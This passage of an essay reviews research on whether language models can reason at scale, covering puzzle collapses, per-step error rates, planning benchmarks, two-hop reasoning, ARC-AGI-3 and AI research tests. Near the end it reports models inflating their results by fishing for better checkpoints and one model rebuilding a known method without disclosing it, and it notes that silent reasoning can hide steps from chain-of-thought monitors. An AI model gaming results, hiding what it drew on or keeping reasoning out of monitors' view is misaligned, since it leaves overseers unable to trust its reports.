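Thinking models wrote more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed. They then wrote fewer, although most models were far below their token limits. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how well such models can use extra computation.

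They also tried putting the solution method for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. The collapse still came at about the same puzzle size. The number of moves didn't explain which puzzle was harder, either. Claude almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suggested that the models may have seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training because they are rare on the web.

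### What the replies changed

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that most of these failures came from the design of the test. Claude Opus wrote most of the paper, and Lawsen corrected several errors in later versions. The objections concern different findings, and some are much stronger than others.

The first is that the models reached their limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit, but the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. The limit does not explain the collapse at seven or eight disks, because even eight disks require only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens.

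Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models deliberately cut their output short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain some incomplete answers and part of the fall in thinking tokens. But it doesn't explain wrong moves well, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

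The objection to River Crossing is correct for the largest puzzles. With a three-person boat, puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, so the models had received zero for not solving them. The revised paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The failures with three pairs still count, because that puzzle has a solution.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on puzzles that have a solution. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. So not all thinking models of the time failed with three pairs, and larger puzzles were not always harder.

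Lawsen also points out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution can be far harder than finding any valid one, so a model that followed the instructions may have tried to solve a harder problem than the researchers were scoring.

The last objection comes from a test in which Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, though there were too few trials to estimate it precisely, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens. A model that can write this program has the general rule in some form, so failures with long lists of moves don't show that it lacks the rule. But the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so *g*, in the terms used earlier, is high. A model that couldn't work out the solution might still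 pass by reproducing the program from memory.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test the models' own reasoning, much as a teacher may ask students to solve an integral by hand when software could do it. This is a fair reason to ban code, but the ban narrows the conclusion, because a model that fails without code and succeeds with it has shown a weakness in carrying out the steps rather than in knowing them.

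None of these objections affects the results on small and medium-sized puzzles. Other studies have also found the collapse in Tower of Hanoi. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) puts the limit for a single answer at roughly seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the puzzle into a series of short requests, each for the next few moves, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed from about eight disks. It also used fewer thinking tokens per request at that size, so this drop in thinking does not depend on having to write a long answer.

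### The arithmetic of long execution

If errors are independent and a single one ruins the solution, a model that makes each move correctly with probability *p* completes *m* moves with probability *p*ᵐ, as in janus's task of 100 steps. For Tower of Hanoi:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
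| 12 | 4,095 | Nearly 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that makes 99.9% of its moves correctly clearly has something close to the right rule, but it fails the ten-disk puzzle about two times in three. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the success rate can drop from high to near zero over a few disks even if the model's accuracy per move stays the same.

This arithmetic alone does not explain the Apple results. A first error at around move 40 suggests an error rate of about one in 40 moves. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks only 46% of the time, but Claude almost always completed them. Claude also made an error before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got through more than 100 moves with ten. The error rate must therefore have changed with the size of the puzzle.

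Random choice of tokens was not the main cause either. Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero so that it would always choose the most probable token, but that token can also be wrong. The model collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random sampling it still solved 18.2% of the puzzles of that size.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for another cause. They separated planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or recall any facts.

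All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when answering without thinking, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that were equally good at a single step, an advantage that a one-step test would have missed.

The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers changed some of the model's earlier answers in the record to wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did on turn 100. Accuracy still fell somewhat when the record had no errors, so length also had an effect. Very large models mostly overcame the effect of length but not that of earlier errors. Apparently, a model trained to continue text tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Earlier errors did not affect Qwen3 models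 with thinking turned on.

If a model gets each step right with constant probability *p*, the longest task it completes with probability *s* has about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps for 99% per-step accuracy, 693 for 99.9% and 6,931 for 99.99%. Improving per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. The researchers also measured how many additions each model could do in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, these figures correspond to about one mistake in 9,800 steps for GPT-5, 1,900 for Claude and 540 for Gemini.

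Sinha and colleagues conclude that people should not mistake failures of execution for an inability to reason. They argue that the models in the Apple experiment knew the plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. This would explain why giving the models the method did not help much, since they already had it. Shojaee and colleagues took the same finding as evidence of a deeper weakness, because following a method should be easier than finding one. Both groups attribute the failure to execution, but they disagree about whether execution is part of reasoning.

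### Scattered slips and repeated mistakes

The pattern of a model's errors can help show whether it has learned the rule. If it has learned the rule but sometimes slips, its errors should be scattered, and asking again should usually produce the right move. If its method is wrong for certain positions, it should fail on those positions repeatedly.

In Tower of Hanoi, the errors seem to be scattered. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without a thinking stage, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. They started a new call for each move, giving the model only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They asked for each move several times, discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other. The system made all 1,048,575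 moves correctly.

If the right move competes with a single wrong one, a lead of *k* votes picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, an error gets through about once in a billion moves, which gives a 99.9% chance of a flawless solution. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. Voting works this well only if errors are independent. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 positions, it never got the same position wrong both times.

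They also found that, with the strategy in the prompt, the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. This makes it more likely that the rising error rate in the Apple experiment came from producing the whole solution in one answer. Models may need both the strategy and short requests, since short requests alone were not enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the strategy was not enough when models had to give one long answer. However, the three experiments used different models, so nobody has isolated the effect of each condition. The million-move result is evidence only about execution, because people had chosen the strategy and divided up the work.

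In Checker Jumping, by contrast, voting can't correct some mistakes because the models make them too consistently. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, also supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time with 12 or more checkers of each color, and so was GPT-5.2 with 15. Both models were using little reasoning.

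With 13 checkers of each color, the puzzle takes 195 moves. Suppose a model makes 194 of them perfectly and gets the remaining one right 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 99.7%, and it solves the puzzle 40% of the time. If it had that same average accuracy on every move, it would solve the puzzle about 55% of the time. Voting with a lead of three would raise the success rate to nearly 100% if the errors were spread evenly, but would lower it to 23% if they were all on one move. A high average accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has the rule for every position.

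The hard moves mostly differed from model to model, so they were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle. The repeated mistakes also depended partly on the prompt. Asking for eight moves ahead instead of one made the models more accurate on the hard moves, perhaps because a wrong move leads to visible trouble later. With this method and voting across overlapping predictions, o4-mini could solve the puzzle with up to 13 checkers of each color, compared with 11 when it made every move in isolation.

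A collapse therefore shows that a model can't reliably complete a task of that length under those conditions. To find out whether it has learned the rule, a tester has to examine individual steps, including the ones it fails most often.

### One ordering rule in two wordings

Tower of Hanoi is so well known that models may have memorized its solution. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses a simpler rule and newly generated problems. Each prompt describes a line of people by comparing neighbors, in shuffled order: "James is in front of Andrew. Joseph is in front of James." The question is whether one person is in front of another. The lines ranged from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 problems at each length.

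Every problem came in two wordings with the same answer. The second reversed some of the sentences, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffled the names and sentences again. Jiang and Zhai argue that a model competent at ordering should answer both versions correctly at every size, since the rule never changes.

GPT-4.1 got at least 94% of the original versions right for lines of up to 128 people. At 1,024 people, it got 77.5% right, but among pairs with two valid answers, it got both versions right in only 56.8%. It got exactly one right in 32.7% and both wrong in 10.5%. Guessing yes or no would get both right in 25% of pairs, so GPT-4.1 was doing more than guessing, but many of its correct answers depended on the wording.

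Similar overall scores can hide this. GPT-5-mini averaged 70% on the original versions and 72% on the reworded ones, but in 32.9% of pairs it got one version right and the other wrong. The averages stayed close because the errors in each direction nearly canceled out.

Shuffling the sentences by itself changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Turning every sentence around lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2. Word choice mattered even more. When the researchers replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's average on the original versions fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered "yes" 78% of the time, although half the right answers were "no". Qwen3.5-27B improved with the same change, and the ranking of the two models reversed.

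Those models answered with little or no reasoning. With GPT-5.4, the researchers varied the reasoning effort:

| GPT-5.4's reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people, original | 4 to 1,024 people, reworded | 2,048 people, original | 2,048 people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

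At high effort, GPT-5.4 was almost perfect up to 1,024 people. At 2,048, it did much worse on the reworded versions, although none of the answers in the table was cut off. Someone who had stopped testing at 1,024 people would have had good reason to think the model could apply the rule at any size.

The drop at 2,048 people is hard to interpret because the choice of which sentences to reword changed along with the length of the line. In GPT-5.4's tests with up to 1,024 people, the sentences that were turned around all described one continuous stretch at the end of the line. At 2,048, each sentence had an even chance of being turned around, so the two forms were mixed throughout. Jiang and Zhai therefore do not attribute the failures to length alone. In tests of other models, choosing the sentences at random along the line usually lowered accuracy even when the line stayed the same length.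 The tests with the original wording had no such change, so their smaller drop, to 94.0%, is probably better evidence that length affects accuracy.

The task also has a shortcut. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one comparison. If the only sentence about Heather is "Heather is in front of Charles", Heather must be first, and the model doesn't need the rest of the chain. GPT-5.4's success is therefore not evidence that it can link 1,023 comparisons. A failure wouldn't show that the chain was too long either, because the model might have failed to find the right sentence among more than a thousand.

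A token limit can also cause failures, as in the dispute over the Apple puzzles. With thinking turned on and a budget of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B got 100% of its finished answers right on the original versions and 99.6% on the reworded ones. Counting unfinished answers as wrong lowers these figures to 87.0% and 79.1%.

In a smaller experiment, the models had to decide whether a conclusion followed from rules such as "If *a* and *b*, then *c*". GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 90% of pairs with four rules and 36% of those with 32. The larger problems had both longer proofs and more irrelevant rules, so this result doesn't show which caused the decline.

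### Gradual decline and sudden failure

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline with problem size more closely. The researchers tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on four tasks: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string has an even number of ones, and finding the number at a given position in a list. The problems had 2 to 500 items.

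The probability of a right answer fell roughly exponentially with the number of items, *n*:

*P*(*n*) = *P*∞ + (*P*₀ − *P*∞) × exp(−*n*/ν).

Here *P*₀ is the success rate that the curve implies for a problem of size zero, *P*∞ is the rate it approaches on very large problems, and ν sets how quickly performance declines. On the addition task, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If *P*∞ is close to zero, independent errors would produce the same curve, with an error rate of about 3.7% per number for the smallest model and 0.27% for the largest. The researchers assumed an exponential curve and found that it fitted well, but this doesn't prove that the models' errors were independent.

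For addition, ν grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so a model with twice as many parameters could handle lists about 1.6 times as long. Handling lists ten times as long would take about 28 times as many parameters. The larger models did not consistently use fewer tokens when they succeeded. These results come from one family of models, and better training or more thinking could change the numbers. For these models, one model's failure on a list of 100 numbers is weak evidence that a larger model would also fail.

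Models failed more suddenly at counting. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), Dai and Fan asked more than 100 model versions to count the identical symbols in a row, such as "a, a, a". They lengthened the row until the model could no longer count reliably. Every model reached that point far below the length of text it could accept.

Models usually gave the exact number below their limit, but above it their answers were often far off and tended to be round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. A model that added one for each symbol and occasionally missed one would instead be off by small amounts. The researchers conclude that models match the symbols to a limited supply of internal states, like counting on fingers, and guess when the supply runs out. For several models, changing the letter or the separator moved the limit, which suggests that they don't use one general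 counter.

Versions with more reasoning often used several times as many tokens but could count only slightly further, and some could not count as far. On the ordering task, by contrast, extra reasoning had raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by more than 20 points. The difference may arise because a model can search for names in a line of people but has nothing to mark its place among identical symbols. If so, keeping its place may be an auxiliary task demand. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the best model also had a limit, of 416 items, on a related task with varied records.

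Dai and Fan's results support the claim that the models they tested did not count by applying one rule that works at every length. The results do not establish their broader conclusion that all models lack "open-ended logical generalization", because a model could fail to count 1,000 letters and still apply a different rule reliably, as GPT-5.4 did with lines of up to 1,024 people.

### Whether people would pass

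People would fail many of these tests too if they had to work from memory. Few could recite 1,023 moves of Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, and hardly anyone could hear 1,023 comparisons once and say who was in front. Nobody would conclude from these failures that people don't understand what "in front of" means.

Jiang and Zhai base their approach on Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, but unlike Chomsky, they don't allow for slips. They require a right answer to every problem in every wording. A person who understands ordering perfectly but makes one careless mistake in a thousand questions would fail. Their standard helps find where a model becomes unreliable, but failing to meet it does not by itself show that the model lacks the rule.

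A fair comparison would also give both sides similar aids. A person solving Tower of Hanoi can usually see the disks and doesn't need to remember where they are. A thinking model can likewise write notes and refer back to the whole prompt. With paper and enough time, a careful person could cross off the comparisons one by one and check the result. By that standard, GPT-4.1's dependence on wording looks more like a real weakness, although it had to answer without any notes.

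The kinds of mistakes may matter more than their number. Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually get better at a task as they repeat it, while the models run without thinking got worse. Someone who loses track while counting a long row of letters will often notice and start again, but many of the models gave a confident round number.

The Stroop task, a test from psychology, shows a similar difference. A person sees color words printed in other colors, such as "BLUE" in red ink, and has to name the ink color. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Suketu Patel and colleagues with two models from 2024. On lists of five mismatched words, GPT-4o named the colors correctly 91% of the time. On lists of 20, it was right 1% of the time and mostly read the words instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to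 10% on lists of 40. Both models were almost perfect when the lists contained only rows of X's, so length alone was not the problem.

Some of the models solved the task perfectly when they wrote code, but Patel argues that this avoids the ability being tested, just as a person could avoid reading the words by blurring their vision. That argument is reasonable for a test of resisting a habit, but less reasonable for a test of working out a long sum, which most people would do on paper. Patel also says that more training data would probably let language models handle longer lists, and that the team is not claiming they can't do the task.

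No person or computer could pass at every size, because time and memory eventually run out. But people can explain why a rule such as the one for ordering has no largest case, and they can recognize when a problem has become too long for them to trust their answer. Researchers could ask a model for both, along with the answer.

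## Reported failures tested again on later models

Researchers can also give an old test to each new model. If a later model succeeds, that can refute a claim that no model of its kind can do the task, but it doesn't refute a report that an earlier model failed.

### Stacking blocks in disguise

Planning means finding a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In Blocksworld, a common test, a hand moves one block at a time between stacks and a table. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues included it in *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models. They used 600 problems with three to five blocks, and the same 600 with their wording disguised.

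The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the ordinary words with unrelated ones. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which the actions are "attack", "feast", "succumb" and "overcome", and an object can be attacked only when "province", "planet" and "harmony" hold. This means that the hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, it is on the table and the hand is empty. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because the meanings of the words don't affect it. A model that relies on text about blocks in its training data should do worse on the disguised version.

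GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary problems and, with the better of two prompts, 4.3% of the disguised ones. *PlanBench* called language models "pretty ineffective" at such reasoning "as of right now". In a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues made the much broader claim that language models "cannot plan themselves", although the models can suggest plans for other software to check.

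By September 2024, larger models still did little better on the disguised problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared ten of them. The best, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no model reached 5% on the disguised ones. Explaining what each disguised word stood for raised GPT-4's score only to 10%, so the strange vocabulary was not the only problem.

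The researchers also tested OpenAI's o1-preview, released a week earlier, which reasons at length before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger ordinary problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks.

o1-preview refuted the broad claim only if it counts as the kind of language model the claim was about. Valmeekam and colleagues called it a "large reasoning model" and held that it differed fundamentally from earlier models, which they thought produced answers by "approximate retrieval". They named a difference other than its score, which was the extra training and computation they believed o1 used for reasoning. Without such a difference, any model that passed could be moved into a new category and the claim could never be refuted, just as a forecast can't be refuted if more scale can always be added to it. If the claim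 covers only models without this extra training and computation, it has held up fairly well. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, which has no thinking stage, solved 92% of a set of ordinary block problems but 18% of disguised ones, even with a chain of thought.

The same paper shows that the earlier models did not fail for lack of parameters. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, did very well on both versions, typically writing 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised problem. Llama 3.1, which is about 12 times as large, had solved at most 3.5% of the disguised problems in *PlanBench*. The two models were not given identical problems, but the gap between their results is very wide.

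More recent models have nearly solved the original test. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four *PlanBench* datasets, including Mystery Blocksworld. Its scores varied by only about one point between datasets, so the model must have solved nearly all the disguised block problems. Progress was uneven, however, as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than within the planning system the paper proposes.

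Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and have since extended it to newer models. They generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and disguised them with random strings. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan.

| System | Ordinary problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
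|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a prize-winning planning program) | 234 | 234 |

DeepSeek-R1 and the other successful models still produce one token at a time, so the claim that models of this kind cannot plan is false. But the table understates what the older models could do, because the prompt told every model to provide only the plan. GPT-5 could reason before answering, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 had to write plans of up to hundreds of steps without reasoning first.

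Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight kinds of problem despite the disguise, apparently from their structure. Its results on those four could partly reflect similar problems in its training data. It solved 104 problems of those kinds without the disguise and 97 with it. On the kinds it never recognized, it solved 141 without the disguise and 134 with it. If recognition had been the main reason for its success, the disguise should have lowered its score much more on the kinds it never recognized.

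Some of the original criticism still stands. A conventional planner guarantees that its plans are valid, whereas a language model needs a separate program to check them. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they write that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage in finding the shortest one.

### Combining two facts without written steps

To answer "Who created Kevin's favorite programming language?", a model has to find the language and then its creator. This is easy if the model can write "Python" first. Researchers have asked whether it can also answer without writing that step. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), Ofir Press and colleagues described a "compositionality gap" in 2023, where models could give each fact separately but failed on the question that combined them.

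Successes on such questions were also hard to interpret, because a model might have read the combined fact somewhere. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled this out by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as which programming languages someone named Kevin likes. The models often answered the combined question correctly without writing any steps, which is strong evidence against the claim that they cannot combine facts this way at all. They also succeeded when the two facts appeared together in training or in the prompt. The paper leaves open how the ability changes with model size.

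A second group of tests puts both facts in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, report that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting premises. They then trained a three-layer transformer on an artificial version of the task. Like the large models, it guessed at random, but after a long period of training it suddenly reached 100% accuracy. A model's failure at this task therefore doesn't show that its design prevents it from learning the task, although large models trained on ordinary text might never improve in the same way.

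In November 2026 this failure was still common in models of moderate size. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, by asking for a person's year of birth. Every model scored at least 99.1% when it needed only one fact. When the models had to go through a second person to find the year, most stayed near random guessing, and only the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. The paper says that larger models trained on more data "may well do better", so its claim applies only to the models it tested.

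No single score covers this history, because some tests use facts from training and others use facts in the prompt. The evidence refutes the claim that models cannot combine two facts without writing out the steps, but it supports the claim that they often do not at the sizes tested. The difference matters to people who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, because they depend on the model having to write its reasoning down. A model that can combine two facts silently can leave out some of the steps. It could also reason further in a chain of thought of the same length.

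### ARC puzzles and the software around a model

In 2019 François Chollet published ARC, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applying it to a new grid. Models that answered immediately improved little on it as they grew larger. The first large gains came from OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason before they answer. Models without such reasoning still did badly in March 2026.

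The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions. A player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. People can solve all the games. In spring 2026, ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, reported in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. It found that the models often identified what a single action did but misinterpreted the game as a whole.

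Part of the problem was the software that connected the models to the games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software and 38.3% with two settings turned on, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning available and one that condenses long conversations. The parameters were the same both times, so the first score understated what the model could do.

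A later model, GPT-6 Astra, did far better under both conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on non-public games with the standard software, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with software that also keeps its private reasoning. The difference was largest at the low reasoning setting, where it scored 17.5% with the standard software and 98.0% with the other.

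Both the 0.43% and the 62.7% scores come from the standard version, so better software can't explain the rise. The scoring did change in between. ARC Prize stopped comparing models with the second-best person on each level and began comparing them with more typical players, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. That makes a high score easier to get, but it probably accounts for at most a small part of the increase.

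ARC Prize had predicted that models would keep needing more actions than people on this test, even after they could finish the games. That prediction was wrong, because Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when it ran at its highest reasoning setting with its private reasoning kept. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. This is still true, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often lacks both.

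### Theorems that nobody had proved

In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed difficult mathematics among the tasks that the largest models could not do. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on the hardest level of the FrontierMath test. Later that year, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%.

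Models have also solved problems that people had not. In March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. "I'll have to revise my opinions," he wrote of generative AI in a note that Willison (2026) quotes. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (*A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Smithsonian Magazine).

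In October, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, even the best method needs a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly. An internal Claude model found the core of it on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input, and the proof checker Lean has verified the result. OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis independently at about the same time.

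This is much better evidence of an ability than a high score on a published test. Lean rejects a proof with a wrong step, and the model could not have copied a proof that did not yet exist. In the terms used earlier, *g* is practically zero, so one success is enough. That success refutes the view that language models, however trained, can only retrieve and rearrange what they have read, unless "rearrange" includes discovering a proof.

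OpenAI's result is also an example of something that small tests would miss. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that its algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. Someone who ran the program would therefore never see it do better than the obvious method, because the advantage is visible only in the proof.

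These results don't refute several earlier claims about what models can't do. GPT-3 and PaLM failed at difficult mathematics, and a 2026 model's success doesn't change that. A proof that took 14 million tokens doesn't show that a model can reason without writing, would succeed on most problems of similar difficulty, or can plan reliably. The results also don't refute Searle's argument about understanding.

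Failures on open problems are especially weak evidence that a model lacks reasoning ability, since excellent mathematicians fail on them too. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased model tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, but improved a known bound on a related problem.

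### A failure with thousands of dollars to spend

AI systems have been less successful at inventing new ways to train AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong existing method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO was too new to be in either model's training data. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time to run experiments, study the results and try again, but no internet access.

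GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, which is no real improvement, according to Owen's (2026) full report. Both models inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Choosing the best of many prompts inflates a score in the same way.

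This null result is stronger evidence than a failure on a single prompt such as the car-wash question. The models could write code, see what went wrong and change course, so a misread instruction or an unlucky first idea should have mattered much less. The task was also known to be possible, because people had already done it. In a further experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and the model still did not match the original result, so it had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

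The result still doesn't show that language models can't do such research. It covers only two models and one invention, and a larger budget or better software might have changed the outcome, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. The standard was also unusually high, because SDPO is a published success and most human research projects produce nothing as good. A fair comparison would give the same task and budget to human researchers who had not heard of SDPO, since many of them might also fall well short of its gain.

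Owen and Bye write only that AI is far from automating this research "as of right now", a phrase *PlanBench* also used in 2022. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also limits its claim to the present with the word "yet". It draws on two case studies and argues that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks with easily checked results.

### Why these histories can mislead

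When a later model succeeds at a task an earlier one failed, the result rarely shows what the earlier model lacked. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning was the likely cause of its improvement in planning, and QwQ-32B's results support this view. But GPT-5 also differs from GPT-3.5 in its training data and probably in its size.

Published tests also become part of the training data. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected this as early as 2024 and replaced the words of Mystery Blocksworld with random strings, after which o1-preview's score fell from 52.8% to 37.3%. They had also changed the format of the problems, so the fall may not have been due to contamination. Epoch AI found a clearer case, because by the time it finished its report, newer models had apparently been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without disclosing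 this, but neither it nor Claude Fable 5.1 fully solved the task. The models' apparent exposure to the paper would have made success poor evidence of inventiveness, but it makes their failure more informative.

Reports of failure may even lower later models' scores. The model that improved the bound related to the Riemann hypothesis at first expressed doubt about its finding and reached the result only after some encouragement. Anthropic suggests the model may have learned from its training data how limited AI models are.

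Selection is the hardest problem to correct. People retell confident denials that turned out to be wrong more often than ones that held. Suppose later models overturn 30 of 100 published claims of inability, and writers are five times as likely to mention an overturned claim as one that held. Overturned claims will then make up 150 of every 220 mentions, or 68%, although only 30% of the claims were wrong. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns of a similar bias in reports of how much AI contributes to AI research. The planning record is less open to this bias than most, because Valmeekam and colleagues fixed their 600 problems in 2022 and kept publishing results on them, good or bad.

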